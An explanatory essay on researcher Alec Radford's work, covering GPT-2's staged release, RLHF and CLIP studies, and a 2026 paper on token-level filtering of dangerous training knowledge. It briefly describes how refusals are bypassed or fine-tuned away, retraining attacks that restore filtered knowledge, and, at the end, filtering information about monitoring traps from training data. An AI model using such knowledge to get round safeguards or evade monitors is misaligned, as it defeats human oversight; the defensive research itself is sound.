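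Different results convinced different people of the case for scaling. The pseudonymous writer Gwern treats GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence, and Radford was one of many contributors to that model. But OpenAI decided to build GPT-3 before anyone could see what it would do. Brockman says the sentiment neuron had already persuaded the company to scale up, and Amodei says GPT-1 persuaded him. GPT-2 then helped OpenAI raise money for later work. Luan demonstrated a slightly larger version of it to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other executives at the last meeting before Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI. Radford had the most influence on the people who made those early decisions, and most of the public didn't see that influence.

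### Could someone else have done it?

The best argument for crediting Radford is that the same approach worked more than once. A single success with text might have been good timing, but the approach also worked for images with CLIP and for speech with Whisper, and Radford is listed first on both papers. The method was again partly borrowed. Radford and colleagues described CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT, which Stanford researchers had developed for medical images and their accompanying reports. They added a much larger and more varied collection of data, and tests on material unlike anything in the usual benchmarks. Choosing which of many published ideas will benefit from that treatment is a real skill, and an unusual one in a field that rewards new methods.

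This pattern could reflect a partnership or the whole laboratory, since Jong Wook Kim is an equal contributor on both CLIP and Whisper, and Sutskever is an author on every one of these papers from the review network to Whisper. DCGAN is some evidence against crediting the laboratory, because Radford did that work before joining OpenAI, without Sutskever or OpenAI's budget. A list of famous papers also leaves out whatever Radford tried that did not work.

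Without Radford, pre-training would almost certainly still have taken over language research in 2018 or soon after, given ULMFiT, ELMo and BERT. It is less certain that someone else would have built a very large model that people could instruct in plain words. Google had the parts and at least one person who wanted to build it, so a delay of a year or two seems more likely than a completely different history, though nobody can test this.

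OpenAI didn't depend on Radford by the end. METR's analysts measured a fast fall in its models' loss that began in February 2026, more than a year after he had left. But by then every leading laboratory knew that pre-training worked. Sutskever told Huang that the hard part in the early days was realising that predicting the next token was a worthwhile goal. Radford would have been hardest to replace in 2017, when few people would have spent a month of computing time on predicting the next character of Amazon reviews.

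## What has Radford said and published about AI risk?

Radford has said little in public, and very little about AI risk. Nearly everything on the subject that carries Radford's name is joint work, including the 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, several OpenAI papers on which Radford was a supporting author, and a 2026 paper with one coauthor.

### In Radford's own words

In February 2019 Radford spoke to VentureBeat about GPT-2, explaining that a transformer learns to look back over the words it has read. After "mister", for example, it can search the earlier text for a name that is likely to come next. Radford called it "super exciting" that the model showed promise at translation and summarisation without explicit training on either.

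Radford and Jeffrey Wu also described limits on what GPT-2 could do. It could process no more than about a page of text, and it sometimes got numbers wrong or changed the subject for no reason. The article's warnings about fake news and fake reviews, however, are quotations from OpenAI. The company said that "a rough consensus within the organization" about the potential for misuse had guided its decision to withhold the model. The interview does not show whether Radford argued for that consensus or merely went along with it.

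Radford's other public appearances add little. Radford's 2020 guest lecture at Berkeley, "Learning from Text", was a technical lesson on language models. The 2025 subpoena concerned copyright, so it is unlikely to have drawn out views on AI risk. It is unconfirmed whether Radford signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk or the 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, or has discussed risk in posts as @AlecRad. Even if Radford were confirmed to have said nothing, that would reveal little, since researchers keep quiet for many reasons, including their employer's wishes and a dislike of publicity.

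### GPT-2's staged release

Radford is the first of seven authors listed on the February 2019 post in which OpenAI announced GPT-2 and explained why it would release only the smallest of the four models. OpenAI also withheld the training data and code. It feared that people would use the larger models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. The post called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

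They knew other groups could build the same model. Holding it back would limit who had it at first and give researchers time to discuss what to do. The post also urged governments to monitor the spread and social effects of AI more systematically, and a footnote suggested that politicians consider penalties for misusing such systems. These are among the few policy proposals published under Radford's name.

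Many academic researchers disliked the decision. Some thought GPT-2 was nothing special, and some suspected OpenAI of using secrecy to attract publicity. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop ULMFiT the year before, took the worry about misuse seriously but asked how much protection the delay offered. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he estimated that an outsider could train the full model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. A government planning to interfere in a foreign election could easily afford this, but small organisations that might study the model or build defences could not.

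Howard also saw a good argument for waiting. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is expected to warn those affected before publishing the details, and Howard did not want AI researchers to adopt a looser standard. Howard said "Frankly, I don't know" about whether it was worse to release the model, which would bring misuse sooner, or to withhold it, which would leave people with weaker defences and less understanding.

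In May OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter version and gave the two larger ones to selected partners. Radford was the second of eight authors on this update, after Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. OpenAI said it had considered how easily people could use each size to write coherent text, how soon others would build an equivalent, and whether anyone was already misusing the smaller model.

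OpenAI released the third model in August and reported what it had learned in six months. More than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a model of the largest size. Cornell researchers had surveyed readers about GPT-2 news articles, using the better samples picked out by a person, as someone running a disinformation campaign might do. In one group of readers, 72% found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

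OpenAI's research suggested that automatic detectors of machine-written text were right between 90% and about 95% of the time, while a practical system might need 99.9% or more. Suppose a website has a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both human-written and machine-written posts. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 human-written ones.

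OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that doesn't show that the delay prevented any. Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters by August, so OpenAI could not have held the technology back for long. The delay did give outside researchers time to test how convincing and detectable the text was before anyone could download the largest version. Irene Solaiman and colleagues described the episode in a longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, on which Radford is seventh of 15 authors.

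It is unclear how much of this policy came from Radford. Howard noted that Brundage, the lead author of an earlier report on malicious uses of AI, had been heavily involved in the decision. Radford led the research that created the problem and agreed to sign the explanation, which is evidence that he gave the policy some support, but not that he designed it.

### Human feedback and the study of CLIP

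Radford was also a supporting author on early work that trained language models on human judgements. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, with Radford fifth of eight authors, fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce text that people preferred. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward one night, and by morning the model was writing the sexually explicit text that human raters had rated lowest. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, with Radford seventh of nine authors, applied the method to summaries. People preferred these summaries to those of a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written examples. OpenAI later used the same general method to train ChatGPT.

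Two studies examined CLIP in 2021. In one, Gabriel Goh and seven co-authors, with Radford listed seventh, found single neurons that responded to a concept in several forms, such as a photograph of a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". The work resembles the search for the sentiment neuron. It also exposed a weakness in CLIP, which classified an apple as an iPod when the team stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

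Radford was the fourth of six authors on a paper by Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues about CLIP's social risks. They gave CLIP photographs of people and a list of possible labels that included animals and words for criminals. CLIP assigned about 5% of all the images to a non-human category, compared with about 14% of the images of Black people. Adding the label "child" sharply reduced the errors for young people, so some of the harm depends on the categories a user chooses.

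### Why filter the training data?

Radford made their most direct contribution to AI safety after leaving OpenAI. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Radford tested whether a developer can prevent a model from learning a dangerous subject. Rathi, the lead author, had support from Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers, while Radford was independent.

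Developers add most safeguards after pre-training, when the model already has dangerous knowledge. They can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals, and anyone who has the model's parameters can fine-tune the refusals away. "Unlearning" methods try to remove the knowledge itself, but a little retraining usually brings it back. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can also screen questions and answers, though people have found easy ways around those screens. Rathi and Radford concluded that it is extremely hard to remove an ability that a model gained in pre-training.

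Kyle O'Brien and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that removing whole documents about dangerous subjects from training data worked well, as had a team at Anthropic. Rathi and Radford wanted to filter individual tokens, partly because GPT-2 had learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. A model could pick up dangerous knowledge in the same way, from a few sentences in a document that is mostly about something else.

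They could not afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for the knowledge they wanted to remove. They wanted the models to stay good at everything else, especially biology, which is the hardest to protect because it overlaps with medicine. They defined medicine to include symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not psychology, public health, or biochemistry with no medical use.

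### Labelling and removing tokens

Rathi and Radford first needed examples of medical tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder that Google had built for its Gemma 2 model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They had Anthropic's Claude models describe each feature and decide whether it was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had about 600 left.

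A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above the average). The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features at all, until no more tokens qualified. This second step catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where "catheter" is obviously medical but the instruction is only useful with "insert".

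Running Gemma over the entire training set would have taken too much compute, so they used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. It combines two language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or computer security depending on what comes before and after it. The classifier's labels differed from the original ones on about 11% of tokens.

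They then tried two ways of filtering. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. The loss becomes, apart from averaging:

L = −Σ mₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 0 if token t is medical and 1 otherwise. The sentence stays intact, which helps the model predict the ordinary words, but the model can still learn something about medical words from seeing them in context. Removal prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a blank placeholder, which leaves gaps in the text.

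Filtering by document is much cruder. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of their tokens were medical, so removing them discarded a lot of harmless text. Document filtering also missed medical passages elsewhere, since only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens.

### What the filtered models could still do

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. To measure the effect of filtering, they calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss on medical text. An unfiltered model would need about 1/7000 of the computation used to train the largest model with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Filtering became more effective as the models grew.

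The trend is more reliable than the exact figure. As with Chinchilla, larger models got proportionally more text, so computation rises roughly with the square of model size. The largest model was about 30 times the size of the smallest and would have needed about 900 times the computation. A ratio of 7,000 is outside that range, so it appears to depend on extending the curve for unfiltered models below the smallest model in the series.

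Masking and removal also change the loss directly, which makes filtering look more effective than it is, so the pair tested the largest models on medical exams too. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from Indian entrance exams and the other from the American licensing exam. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects did not change noticeably. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical ability.

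The models were also much worse at answering ordinary health questions. Rathi and Radford report in their main text that the models' answers were a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's, but in a chart caption they give a drop of up to a factor of 20. One model trained with masking answered that bullying and social media cause botulism, a kind of food poisoning. It had lost the knowledge but still answered fluently, so a developer would also need to train such a model to decline these questions.

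Wu, Radford's main partner on GPT-2, argued in 2021 that a model may need to know about bad material to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained with masking did slightly worse than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

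Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. This fits with another result, which showed that filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer questions about another.

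### How long the protection lasts

Someone with a copy of the model can try to teach it the missing subject. Rathi and Radford simulated this by fine-tuning their filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. They compared this with an attack on a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attack needed 13 times as much text for the token-removal model as for the RMU model, three times as much for the masking model, and 1.5 times as much for the document-filtering model.

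Filtering makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Under every method, larger models needed less retraining relative to the computation used for pre-training, though RMU's protection weakened fastest. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and teach the missing material back to a version for trusted users, such as medical researchers. They expect this to be affordable for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. A well-funded attacker with the right texts could also teach the material back, which matters most when the developer has published the model's parameters.

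Filtering was about ten times less effective when they began it 40% of the way through training, so a developer has to decide near the start what to exclude. Labeling errors also made it much less effective, and the first few errors did the most harm. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, but this makes the model somewhat less capable in every subject.

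The largest uncertainty is whether the results hold for the models people worry about. A model with 1.8 billion parameters is barely larger than GPT-2. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool. O'Brien's team had already found that document filtering gave little protection when the missing information was in the prompt. The classifier detects text about a subject, which may not be the text that teaches the dangerous skill. It also depends on models far more capable than the one being trained, which will be harder to arrange at the frontier.

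For these reasons they recommend using filtering alongside other safeguards. They still consider filtering "a safer option" than relying on measures taken after pre-training, and describe the risks of misuse, including help with biological weapons, as increasingly pressing. This is the plainest judgement about AI risk in any of these papers, and because the paper has only two authors, the judgement is easier to associate with Radford than a statement signed by a large team.

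The paper also briefly discusses models that might act against their developers' wishes. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering two kinds of text from training data: stories about misaligned AI, which a model might learn to imitate, and information about the traps and monitoring that researchers use to catch bad behaviour. They expect their results to extend to these cases but did not test them. Talkie may eventually provide some evidence, because Levine and colleagues hope to learn how training data shapes a model's behaviour and dispositions by comparing models trained on different sources.
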